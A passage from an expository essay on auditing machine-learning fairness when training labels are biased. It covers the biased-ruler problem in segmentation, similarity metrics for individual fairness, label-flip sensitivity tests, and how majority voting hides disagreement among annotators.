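| COMPAS, by ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The COMPAS row shows that a gap can be small even when the labels are heavily biased. The gap was no larger with every positive label in the disadvantaged group flipped than with none flipped. The features in that data set reveal little about ethnicity, so a model can't easily limit what it learns from the bad labels to one group. The true positive rate fell for the advantaged group as well, so the gap stayed small even though the model got worse for both groups.

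Ceccon and colleagues also looked for signs of label bias that can be detected without correct labels. One of them compares how well a classifier ranks recorded positives above recorded negatives in each group. If the 200 errors in the worked example were scattered at random and a classifier's scores reflected true qualifications, it would rank a random recorded positive above a random recorded negative every time in group A but only 86% of the time in group B, counting ties as half. But when the errors are concentrated in one district, model 1 ranks both groups perfectly, so the comparison does not detect the bias.

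### The biased ruler

In all those experiments, the researchers kept a set of unaltered labels, but an auditor usually has to test a model on labels from the same source as the training data. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) use the term "biased ruler" for the way flawed labels distort measurements of a model's unfairness.

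One study examined programs that outline breast tumours on MRI scans. Its data set contains 1,506 patients, each with an outline from expert radiologists and another from an existing program. The program's outlines were worse for younger patients. The researchers scored a model by how far its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap in score between the best- and worst-served age groups was 0.040 against the experts' outlines and 0.056 against the program's. The model's predictions were the same in both cases, so the flawed reference alone made the gap look 40% larger.

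They then trained a model on the program's outlines and scored it against the experts'. The gap rose to 0.066, 66% more than for the model trained on experts' outlines. Label bias can't explain the whole disparity, though, because the model trained on experts' outlines also had a gap. Giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases barely changed that gap. Parikh and colleagues conclude that tumours in younger patients are harder for a model to learn.

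Scoring against biased labels can also hide a growing gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* used 30,000 pictures of faces, leaving the outlines of men's faces unchanged and shrinking a chosen share of the women's. When that share increased from a half to three quarters, the gap between the two groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured on the biased outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured on the original ones.

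For example, suppose a group of qualified applicants have identical records, and 40% of them are wrongly labeled negative. The rule that best fits the labels accepts them all, so it appears to be wrong about 40% of them but is actually right about everyone. If 60% are labeled negative, the best-fitting rule rejects them all. Its apparent error is still 40%, but it is now wrong about everyone. At 90%, the apparent error falls to 10%, although the rule still rejects every applicant. The measured error is largest when about half the labels are wrong, and it shrinks beyond that point because the rule reproduces more of the mistakes.

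Fairness constraints measured against the same biased labels gave mixed results. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, a penalty for violating equalised odds left the true gap at 5.7 points, compared with 5.5 without the penalty. On a set of skin images, the penalty reduced the gap from 19.6 to 13.9 points, but those images have no single agreed outline to treat as the truth.

The researchers had more success when they trained models on part of the data and flagged places in the remaining images where the models' confident predictions contradicted the recorded outline. For women, the flagged share of the outlined area rose from 3.1% when none of their outlines were shrunk to 9.3% when a quarter were and 15.0% when half were. For men, it stayed around 3%. The signal weakened once all the women's outlines were shrunk, because the models had learned the error. The researchers caution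 that confident disagreements may reflect harder images or a poor model rather than bad labels.

Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, found another way that the labels used for scoring can mislead. They tested a model that outlines the bones and discs of the neck on MRI scans, and scored its outlines for 76 scans against two sets of labels. None of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference by sex, race or age when the labels were experts' outlines, but 11 did when the labels came from a second model, all of them for age. Yet the gap between the best and worst age groups was smaller with the second model's labels, at 0.6 points of overlap compared with 2.7 with the experts'.

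The two models had learned partly from the same experts' outlines, so they made similar mistakes and agreed closely. This reduced the variation in scores within each age group to about a quarter of its previous level, which made a tiny difference between the groups detectable. Juni and colleagues regard the age difference as real but too small to matter clinically. They also note that only about 20 of the 76 patients were Black, so the tests could easily have missed a difference by race.

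The four comparisons, in percentage points of overlap, point in different directions:

| Images | Gap on biased or machine-made labels | Gap on original or expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, by age | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Faces, half of women's outlines shrunk | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Faces, three quarters of women's outlines shrunk | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Neck bones and discs, by age | 0.6 | 2.7 |

To correct a measured gap, an auditor therefore needs to know how the label errors arose and how much the model has learned to reproduce them. She can't simply add or subtract a standard amount.

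### Inferring from a gap, or from none

Suppose an auditor finds equal true positive rates in groups A and B but a higher false positive rate in B. Missed positives in group B's labels would produce this pattern, as in the 80% and 30% row of the earlier table, but a model that is worse at recognising unqualified people in group B would produce it too. The gap gives her a reason to examine the people the model accepted despite negative labels, since any accepted applicants who were wrongly labelled negative must be among them. It doesn't justify changing the model to remove the gap. For model 2, that would mean rejecting qualified people from group B or accepting unqualified people from group A.

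If she finds no gap, she can still put a limit on the true one, but that limit depends on her evidence about how many labels are wrong. Suppose that group A's labels are correct, that missed positives are the only errors in group B's labels, and that both groups have a recorded true positive rate (TPR) of 80%. By the formula for the true TPR, if 10% of group B's qualified members are mislabelled, the group's true rate is between 8 points lower and 2 points higher than group A's. If 40% are mislabelled, it is between 32 points lower and 8 points higher.

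A perfect score on the recorded labels should reassure her least. A model with no recorded false positives has rejected everyone with a negative label, including every qualified person whose label is wrong. Model 1 has no recorded false positives, so she knows it rejected all the mislabelled applicants in group B, however many there were.

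## Can a similarity metric avoid the bias in the labels?

The Dwork condition itself uses no labels. If an auditor could also measure the distances between people without labels, she would avoid the label bias that undermines group error rates. Whether she can do so depends on where the similarity metric comes from.

In the original worked example, 200 qualified members of group B, all from one district, have negative labels. Suppose everyone from that district belongs to group B. One metric puts two people at distance 0 if they have the same true qualification and at distance 1 if they don't. Another does the same with recorded labels instead of true qualifications. The table gives the number of pairs at distance 0 who get different decisions.

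| | Model 1 (matches recorded labels) | Model 2 (matches true qualifications) |
|---|---|---|
| Metric from true qualifications | 160,000 | 0 |
| Metric from recorded labels | 0 | 200,000 |

A metric based on true qualifications lets the auditor find all 200 qualified people whom model 1 rejects, because each of them conflicts with the 800 qualified people it accepts. A metric based on recorded labels places the 200 as far as possible from those 800 and at distance 0 from the 1,000 unqualified applicants, so she finds none of them and would reject model 2 for accepting them. Model 1's decisions match the recorded labels, so its column also gives the result of testing the labels themselves.

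### Metrics learned from predictive features

One common proposal comes close to using the recorded label itself as the metric. Eva considers the idea that two people are alike if they share the traits that predict the outcome. A learning program would choose the traits and their weights. In the example, everyone from the district has a negative label, so the district predicts the label very well. An accurate program will give it a lot of weight, which produces something like the second row of the table. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, criticise earlier methods that measure similarity by class labels, because the labels may be biased and fairness rules are supposed to address injustices that the training data may not reveal.

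Eva goes further and argues that the program that builds the metric is itself a predictive algorithm, so its fairness has to be tested too. Testing it with the Dwork condition requires another metric, which requires another program, and so on without end. A defender could test the program by some other criterion, but would then have to explain why the Dwork condition applies to every predictive algorithm except this one. The remaining option is to leave the program untested, which Eva calls "blind faith".

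Equally accurate models can also produce different similarity metrics, and accuracy then gives no reason to prefer one over another. This is an example of the Rashomon effect. If one model relies on applicants' districts and another on their schools, two people from the same school but different districts are far apart under the first model's metric and close together under the second's.

Dwork and colleagues suggested that people might have a say in how an algorithm compares them with others. Eva replies that many people would have no preference and that others might choose badly. For example, a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might pick a metric that ignores racial bias, and a biased algorithm would then pass the test of individual fairness.

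The regress would stop at labels that someone had good reason to trust. For example, a hospital could learn its metric from a few hundred patients whom specialists had examined carefully, but the metric would then be only as good as the specialists' judgement.

An auditor can sometimes reduce the effect of the biased labels by hiding group membership from the program. Suppose that 200 of group A's qualified applicants also came from the district, all with correct labels. Half of the district's qualified applicants would then have positive labels, and without group membership the program would give them all the same score. The 200 mislabelled people would be at distance 0 from 200 people with positive labels, so the auditor could detect them with the Dwork condition. Situation testing depends on the same kind of overlap between groups. If nobody from group A comes from the district, coming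 from there still identifies an applicant as outside group A, and hiding group membership changes nothing. Eva knows of no principled way to decide how strongly a feature can correlate with a protected one before a metric should leave it out.

### Nearest neighbours

The consistency score doesn't need a learned metric, because it finds each person's nearest neighbours without using the labels. It still fails to detect the errors in the example. The five nearest neighbours of a mislabelled applicant are other qualified people from the same district, who all have negative labels too. Everyone's label matches those of their neighbours, so the score is 1.

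The score does fall if the 200 errors are scattered at random among group B's 500 qualified applicants. Suppose each applicant's neighbours all have the same group and true qualification as the applicant. About 60% of a qualified group B applicant's neighbours then have positive labels. Each of the 200 mislabelled applicants adds about 0.6 to the total disagreement, and each of the other 300 adds about 0.4, for a total of about 240. The score is then about 1 − 240/2,000, or 0.88.

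Random errors can produce the same score. If a typist flips a random share e of everyone's labels, the score is 1 − 2e(1 − e) on average, which is 0.88 when e is about 6.4%. The auditor can distinguish these errors from scattered bias by scoring each group separately. Scattered bias gives 1 for group A and 0.76 for group B, while the typist's errors give about 0.88 for both. But this check compares groups again, and a low score in group B could also mean that its members' outcomes are harder to predict from the features in the file.

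### Metrics from human judges

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes getting the distances from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task well and has no explicit biases. Few people can say whether two applicants are exactly 0.3 apart, so the arbiter mostly answers an easier question: is applicant a closer to b or to c? The basic procedure uses one applicant, r, as a reference point:

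1. Use the easy questions to rank everyone by their distance from r.
2. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the ranking.
3. If the two distances differ by more than a chosen margin, split the list in half and repeat step 2 for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in the list the same distance from r.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people x and y as | d(r, x) − d(r, y) |.

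To rank 2,000 applicants, the arbiter must answer roughly 20,000 easy questions but far fewer hard ones. Ilvento also describes how to extend the arbiter's judgements about a sample to people the arbiter has never seen, if a program can learn who is within a given distance of r.

Apart from rounding, the estimate in step 4 is never larger than the true distance. If x is 0.2 from r and y is 0.5 from r, they must be at least 0.3 apart. But if both are 0.3 from r, the estimate is 0 even though they could be as much as 0.6 apart. Ilvento reduces this problem by using several reference points and keeping the largest estimate for each pair. Underestimates are safe for designing a classifier, because a classifier that respects the smaller distances also respects the true ones. They are less helpful for auditing labels, because two applicants who differ may appear identical, and their different labels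 will look like an error even if both labels are correct.

A more serious problem is that the arbiter may share the prejudice of the person who assigned the labels. Let r be a strong applicant from outside the district. An arbiter who recognises ability will place the 200 mislabelled applicants close to r, which reveals all 200 errors. An arbiter who shares the manager's low opinion of the district will place them far from r, which reveals none of the errors, even though this arbiter never saw a label. Ilvento has a version that tolerates errors in the numerical answers up to a fixed limit, but a prejudice this strong would exceed any useful limit.

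One of the four objections to individual fairness in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) is that many biases are implicit, so a sincere and careful arbiter of similarity may still have them. Supporters of the method hope to limit errors by combining many people's judgements, but Fleisher replies that this doesn't remove a bias that most judges share. He recommends using group criteria as well.

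Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn a similarity metric from people's judgments. Twenty Americans who said they had served on a jury read descriptions of 200 defendants and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely each was to commit another crime within two years. Two of the three learning methods treated defendants with equal ratings as similar, and the third learned from how far apart the ratings were. The learned metrics were much better than plain distance between the recorded features at predicting which defendants the participants would rate more alike.

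The metrics therefore captured the participants' opinions, which could have been biased in several ways. The participants saw each defendant's demographic details and criminal history, and a criminal history partly reflects where the police patrol. They also earned a ten-cent bonus for each bail decision that matched the defendant's recorded reoffending, and lost ten cents for each one that didn't. The metrics used the ratings, not the bail decisions, but anyone trying to earn the bonus had a reason to think about who would be rearrested when answering both questions. The participants also disagreed with one another, contrary to Ilvento's assumption that arbiters agree. One participant would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while at least one other would have refused it to every defendant they rated that way.

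In a second test, Wang and colleagues learned a metric from COMPAS scores. Its error rate on comparisons was only 0.02 to 0.05 lower than that of plain distance. A more accurate metric would be of little use for auditing COMPAS, because it would mostly count people as similar when COMPAS had given them similar scores.

### Pairs and rankings instead of distances

Lahoti and colleagues doubt that people can supply numerical distances. They instead ask human judges which pairs of people deserve the same treatment, and record each such pair as a link in a "fairness graph". A learning method then converts the original data into a new form in which linked people are close together. The judges need to consider only a sample of people, and some links can be missing.

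Judges may struggle to compare people from different groups. For example, researchers in machine learning tend to get more citations than equally good researchers in programming languages. Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking each group separately and linking people who rank in the same relative position, such as the top tenth of each group. They argue that rankings within a group are less vulnerable to prejudice against the group as a whole.

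In the worked example, half of group A is qualified, so the method links the top half of group B to qualified people in group A. If the judges rank group B by ability, the 200 mislabelled people are in its top half. They are linked to people with positive labels, so the auditor finds all 200 errors. But if the judges rank everyone from the district last, 200 unqualified people from other districts move up into the top half. The auditor would still find 200 suspicious labels in group B, but all of those labels would be correct. Ranking within groups removes a prejudice that affects the whole group equally, but not one that affects only part of it.

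The method also assumes that people in the same relative position are equally deserving, which is a version of "we're all equal". If only 30% of group B were truly qualified, the method would link 200 unqualified people in group B to qualified people in group A, and the correct labels of those 200 people would look wrong.

### Differences that should not count

A program can also learn a metric without outcome labels, from examples of differences it should ignore. Fleisher mentions methods that learn from hand-picked groups of similar people, or from invented examples that deserve the same treatment as real ones. If the examples in each group differ mainly in the names on their CVs, the program learns to give names little or no weight.

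This would work well in the worked example if someone supplied groups of equally able applicants from different districts. The program would learn to ignore the district, and the other features would then place the 200 close to other qualified people. But someone has to suspect the district first, because if the examples differ only in group membership, the program learns to ignore the group and continues to count the district. Also, if the district's schools do teach less of what the job requires, a metric that ignores the district may cast doubt on correct labels.

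A related method requires a model to pass the attribute-flip test. Fleisher calls it promising but objects that it rules out using a protected feature to correct for disadvantage, as when a university adjusts SAT scores by group.

### Errors that a perfect metric would miss

Fleisher also argues that treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness, however good the metric. A college that rejects everyone satisfies the Dwork condition, and so does a risk tool whose designers add the same large amount to everyone's score for no reason. Fleisher thinks a capable student could rightly call the college's rejection unfair, although others might call these cases unjust or harmful but not unfair. The dispute hardly matters to an auditor of labels, because the labels are wrong either way.

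Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that someone can target particular people without breaking the condition. His "folding map" changes a score x using two chosen points, a and b:

- If x is below a, leave it unchanged.
- If x is between a and b, replace it with 2a − x.
- If x is above b, replace it with x − 2(b − a).

With a = 50 and b = 60, the scores change as follows:

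| Original score | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New score | 45 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

No two people's scores are further apart than before, so the new scores satisfy the Dwork condition if the original ones did. But the order of scores between 50 and 60 is now reversed. If most of group B scored in that range, its stronger members there now rank below its weaker ones. This is close to the "self-fulfilling prophecy" that Dwork and colleagues used as an argument for individual fairness. Räz notes that the change also affects everyone else in the range and everyone above it, so it suits a manipulator only if the groups are unevenly spread or the manipulator doesn't care about harming other people. Group criteria would detect some such manipulations.

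Comparing people with one another can reveal inconsistent errors, but not errors made the same way for everyone. Suppose a manager labels every qualified applicant "unqualified" and every unqualified applicant "qualified". Equally qualified people get the same label, so the labels satisfy the Dwork condition under a perfect metric, even though every label is wrong. If half of each group is qualified, the recorded base rates match as well.

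### Moral judgements and values that resist measurement

Fleisher's other two objections concern whether there can be a correct metric before anyone has decided what is fair. He imagines one university whose system favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for disadvantage. Each could produce a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. Only a moral judgement about the use of race can distinguish the two policies, and the Dwork condition doesn't supply one. The example adds to Jacobs and Wallach's case for regarding similarity as a contested idea.

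A defender can reply that the metric is still a useful way to collect moral judgements and apply them consistently. Fleisher finds this promising, though he says it gives up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. An auditor can accept that, since she only needs a metric that suits her task. But if the judges who supply the metric think the district's applicants deserve less, applying their judgement consistently won't help her.

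The last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't decide. Let A be an ideal applicant, B be Bridget, C be Claire before the retake and C⁺ be Claire after it. Fleisher treats indecision as equal distance from the ideal, which gives

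d(A, B) = d(A, C), d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺), and d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C)

These can't all be true. The first two imply that Claire's distance from the ideal didn't change, while the third says that it fell.

The contradiction depends on treating indecision as exact equality. Ilvento's relaxed version lets an arbiter say that two distances are too close to call, which could cover a difference of 20 points. It wouldn't help the committee decide how to weigh charity work against science prizes. Fleisher considers replacing distances with a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked, but warns that this would constrain decisions less. A partial ranking may be enough for checking labels. If an applicant with a negative label is at least as good in every respect as one with a positive label, the auditor has a reason to investigate, even without knowing how far apart the two applicants are.

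### When two people are enough evidence

A complaint about such a pair can be proved from the two people and their decisions alone, unlike a complaint about group averages. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of proof is what makes a fairness definition individual. The paper says a definition has the "k-finite evidence property" if every violation includes a set of at most k people who prove it, and who would also prove it in any other population where they received the same decisions.

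Two people are enough to violate the Dwork condition. If an applicant from the district and an accepted applicant from elsewhere are at distance 0, model 1 violates the condition by deciding differently about them, whoever else applies. Demographic parity compares the acceptance rates of whole groups, so new applicants can remove a violation without any change for the original ones. Model 1 accepts 300 of group B's 1,000 applicants. If another 400 people joined the group and the model accepted them all, the rate would be 700 out of 1,400, which matches group A's 50%.

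Ben-David and colleagues also propose a definition that doesn't need a metric. Suppose a higher test score never makes an applicant less suitable. If a firm accepts people who scored 60 and 80 but rejects someone who scored 70, those three decisions are evidence of unfairness. With d features, any violation can be shown with at most d + 2 people. The definition doesn't use outcome labels, but it relies on an assumption about how each feature relates to suitability.

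A violation of the Dwork condition doesn't show which of the two people the decision-maker treated badly. Ben-David and colleagues want definitions to specify this, for example by treating acceptance as better than rejection. That would establish who can complain, but not whose label is wrong. If 100 applicants are alike and only one has a positive label, each of the other 99 can point to that person and claim unfair treatment. Yet changing that person's label to negative would remove every conflict. The violations therefore can't show whether the 99 negative labels are wrong or the one positive label is.

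They make a similar distinction between unfairness and error. If a university rejects a student who later graduates with distinction elsewhere, it may simply have misjudged the student. The student has a stronger complaint of unfairness if the university accepted the student's friend from the same school with lower grades. An auditor of labels is looking for errors, so an unfair comparison is only a clue that a label may be wrong. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that labels may be biased in ways their framework can't address.

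### Changing a few labels and retraining

Another way to examine a single decision is to check whether it depends on labels that might be wrong. Research on "dataset multiplicity" in 2023 examined whether a model's prediction would be the same across the many versions of a data set that could exist if some records were unreliable. Its methods suited simple models such as linear regression. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) extended the idea to neural networks in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*.

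Their method begins with a network's prediction for one person, and looks for a small set of training labels that would change it. In a linear regression, the prediction for a person with features x is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, and zᵢ measures how much that label affects this person's prediction. The weights depend only on the features of x and of the training examples. The 2023 work proved that using these weights to choose which labels to flip is optimal for linear regression. Neural networks have no such formula, so Kim and colleagues combine the weights with a measure of how much a training example and the person activate the same parts of the network. They flip the labels that rank highest, retrain the network and check whether the prediction changes.

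They allowed themselves to flip about 0.1% of the training labels and tested 200 people in each of four larger data sets:

| Data set | Training labels | Maximum flipped | Predictions changed by chosen flips | Predictions changed by random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3,702 | 4 | 13.5% | 5% |
| Credit card default | 18,000 | 18 | 9% | 2.5% |
| Bank marketing | 18,292 | 19 | 12% | 4.5% |
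| Adult | 27,132 | 28 | 22% | 7.5% |

For seven of the 200 people from the Adult data set, flipping the single highest-ranked label changed the prediction. In a smaller data set on German credit, Kim and colleagues tried flipping each eligible label in turn and, for 38 of 182 people, found one that changed the prediction.

They fixed the random choices made during training, so the runs differed only in which labels were flipped. But each person's prediction had many chances to change, because the method made up to ten attempts for each number of flips, or as many as 280 retrained networks per person in Adult. The 22% are people for whom at least one of those networks disagreed with the original. The results for random flips suggest that some predictions are unstable under almost any small change to the data.

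If everyone in the table had first passed an attribute-flip test, these results would mean that a decision can depend on a handful of labels even when changing the person's recorded sex or race doesn't affect it. Kim and colleagues used a filter to choose whom to test, and they give passing an attribute-flip test as one possible filter. But they don't report which filter they used, so it isn't clear that the people in the table had passed an attribute-flip test.

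A changed prediction also doesn't prove that any label was biased. Nobody checked whether the flipped labels were wrong, and a borderline applicant's result can depend on one label even when every label is correct. Kim and colleagues found changes for some people far from the borderline too, but those changes still only show that the network is sensitive to the flipped labels. An auditor can use these results as a short list of labels to check for a particular person.

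A stable prediction does not prove that the labels are correct either. Suppose that the 200 mislabelled applicants in the worked example have identical records and that a model gives each of them the majority's label. Flipping 0.1% of the 2,000 labels changes only two. Even if both belong to this group, 198 negatives remain against two positives, so the model still rejects all 200 applicants. Changing the decision would take more than 100 flips, or over 5% of all the labels. The more consistently a manager has mislabelled similar applicants, the more stable the model's rejections of them will look.

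## What each comparison shows when the fault lies with annotators

An auditor has nothing to check a prejudiced manager's judgement against if he labels every file alone. But if several annotators judge each case and the auditor can see their separate answers, she can compare the annotators with one another as well as the people they judged.

### Whom to compare, and who suffers

When a company pays annotators to label online comments as hateful or acceptable, an auditor can make three comparisons. She can compare the people the comments describe, for instance by checking whether annotators mark insults against women as hateful as often as insults against men. She can also compare male annotators with female ones, or compare individual annotators regardless of group.

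| Comparison | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People described, by group | Labels that are harsher on one group | Which annotators were harsh |
| Annotators, by group | A view that one group of annotators tends to hold | Disagreement inside each group |
| Annotators, one by one | An unusually strict, lenient or careless annotator | A prejudice that every annotator shares |

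A wrong label harms the person it describes, as when annotators mark a qualified applicant as unqualified. A majority vote can also discard the view of an annotator whose judgement was sound. These harms often occur separately. If everyone on a panel shares a prejudice against group B, the vote mislabels people without overriding any annotator. When annotators disagree about whether a joke is funny, the vote discards someone's view but gets no fact wrong about anyone. Both harms occur if the only annotator to recognise an insult is outvoted.

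### How a vote hides a minority

Suppose that 20% of annotators find a certain kind of comment hateful and the other 80% don't. In a panel of three drawn at random, the minority view wins if at least two members hold it. The chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so it wins on about 10% of these comments. Larger panels reduce its chances further:

| Annotators per comment | Minority view wins the vote | At least one annotator holds the minority view |
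|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% |
| 11 | 1% | 91% |

An auditor who has the separate answers of a panel of three will see a dissenting vote on about half of these comments. If the dissenters mostly belong to one demographic group, comparing groups of annotators will reveal the pattern. If they don't, she can still find a pattern by noticing that the same people keep dissenting. She can't make either check if she has only the voted labels.

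*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looked for such losses by modelling how each demographic group labels content as safe or unsafe and comparing the results with a model of the majority vote. Most groups had rules that marked some samples as unsafe when the majority had called them safe. This group comparison can find only views common enough within a group for a model to learn.

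Voting can also make things worse for the applicants being labelled. The next table shows the gap between the groups in the share of qualified applicants whom the vote labels correctly. It assumes that each annotator recognises 90% of group A's qualified applicants but a smaller share of group B's, and that annotators make mistakes independently.

| Annotators voting | Each recognises 60% of group B's qualified applicants | Each recognises 40% |
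|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 50 points |
| 3 | 32 points | 62 points |
| 25 | 15 points | 85 points |

A large panel reduces the gap if each annotator is right about group B more often than not, and widens it otherwise. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for the gap in positive labels. As a crowd grows, the gap in its voted labels approaches the gap in the true labels, if there are enough competent annotators to outweigh the rest. If the competent annotators are right at least 80% of the time and the others could always be wrong, more than 62.5% of the crowd must be competent, because 62.5% × 80% is 50%.

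Singer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap for small panels. When all the annotators lean the same way, this limit grows with the size of the panel. They conclude that a small panel's vote accumulates shared bias. The limit shows only that this can happen, but the table gives cases where it does. An auditor who believes the groups have equal base rates can detect a shared bias by comparing the people described. Comparing the annotators won't reveal it, because they all share it.

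### Carelessness or a real difference

How much outvoting an annotator matters depends on why they dissented. The traditional view is that they made a mistake. If each comment has one correct label and each annotator independently chooses it 80% of the time, a majority vote among three annotators is correct about 90% of the time. Outvoting the dissenter then usually removes an error.

The opposing view is that many tasks have no single correct label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes language as inherently ambiguous and annotators as having stable preferences. For example, people with agreeable personalities tend to rate more leniently, and moral values affect judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. On this view, deciding a label by vote replaces real disagreement with unjustified certainty.

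Part of the dispute disappears if the label is meant to record how opinion is divided. Whether 20% or 40% of women find a comment sexist is a factual question, even if women never agree about the comment. For a label such as "has this tumour", the traditional view is more plausible.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested whether carelessness explains the disagreement in HateXplain, a data set of 20,148 online posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were purely between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues think annotators had different thresholds for hate. But careless annotators might also confuse neighbouring categories most often, so the figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

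The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. For each pair of annotators, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words that both highlighted by the number that at least one highlighted. When one annotator chose "hate speech" and the other "offensive", this overlap was above 0.5 in 58% of pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for annotators who chose different labels and 0.57 for those who chose the same one, a difference that chance easily explains.

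Annotators who disagreed had mostly noticed the same words. This is evidence against careless reading, but weaker evidence against hasty judgement, since even someone in a hurry will notice a slur. Finding this pattern required comparing individuals. HateXplain doesn't record annotators' backgrounds, so nobody can compare groups of them. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences from noise.

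They also trained a model on the voted labels, and it classified 80% of the unanimous posts correctly but only 58% of the disputed ones. Training on the proportion of votes for each label instead made no significant difference. A model that learned each annotator's labels separately, then averaged its predictions, scored 55% on the disputed posts. These scores all treat the majority's answer as correct, so a model is marked wrong when its prediction matches the outvoted annotator's label.

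### Nine careful annotators

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, checked for carelessness more directly. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. Each of the nine annotators correctly labelled at least 95% of the clear cases the researchers had hidden among the comments. When a comment reappeared in a later batch, the annotators gave it the same label 93% of the time.

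Even so, the three annotators split on 34.1% of the comments. Two of the three pairs disagree in each split, so two annotators disagreed about 23% of the time on average. Annotators disagreed with their own earlier answers only 7% of the time, and the two rates would be about equal if random slips were the only cause. Most of the disagreement between annotators therefore seems to be real, although the 7% comes from only 96 repeated comments, and the hidden cases were too clear to test borderline judgements.

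Comparing individuals shows that the Moroccan annotators differed more than the Egyptian ones in how often they labelled comments sexist. One Moroccan annotator labelled 55% of comments sexist and another only 33%, while the three Egyptian annotators were all between 32% and 36%. Comparing the dialects is less informative, because either the comments or the annotators could explain why majorities called 49% of the Moroccan comments sexist but only 35% of the Egyptian ones. The data can't show much about gender either, because each dialect's panel had two men and only one woman.

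The vote also hides which annotators a model agrees with. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, agreed with the two stricter Moroccan annotators on 83–85% of test comments but with the most lenient one on only 73%. Smaller models that Bazaid and Zubiaga trained on the voted labels agreed with all three about equally often. Both kinds of model disagreed with the vote on 30–45% of contested comments, compared with 9–23% of unanimous ones. A randomly chosen annotator would also disagree with the vote on a third of the contested comments, so many of the models' errors may reflect the minority's view.

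None of the models could reliably predict which comments the annotators would disagree about. An auditor who has only the labels chosen by vote therefore can't expect a model to recover those disagreements.

Experts can be just as divided. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three raters scored an AI system's answers about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error, and the raters disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. The study's explanation is that the raters used different clinical frameworks. Comparing the raters individually reveals disagreement that averaging their scores would hide. With only three raters, though, it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the framework or the individual rater.

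### Community members and outsiders

Comparing groups of annotators makes most sense when belonging to a group gives people relevant knowledge. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) recruited 828 annotators to judge 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Asian people. One language model wrote the posts, and another added a surrounding conversation to many of them. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

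Some of that disagreement would arise by chance. If 70% of a population would call a post toxic, two random panels of three will reach different majority verdicts about 34% of the time. The direction of the differences is stronger evidence that membership matters. Outsiders saw harm where members saw none more often than the reverse, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people, but the reverse was more common in posts about Asian people.

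So a vote can erase members' view that a remark is harmless, or even friendly, as well as their complaints. Outsiders may outvote them and have the remark removed. A group comparison reveals this, but the auditor has to make it separately for each group that the posts describe. If she pooled the posts, groups whose members object more than outsiders do would partly cancel out groups whose members object less, as opposite labelling errors can within a group's base rate.

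Suvarna and colleagues treated the members' ratings as correct. A model trained on members' labels got 75.2% of the test posts right, compared with 74.9% for one trained on the combined vote and 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels. The test set had 669 posts, so the gap between the first two models was about two posts. But members made up half of these panels, far more than a random draw would usually include.

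*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) makes a case for prioritising the targeted group's view, because its members may understand the harm better from experience and have more at stake. The proposed model predicts how each group of annotators would judge a post about each target group, and adjustable weights set how much each group's judgement counts. Data can't determine the right weights, because choosing them is partly a question of values.

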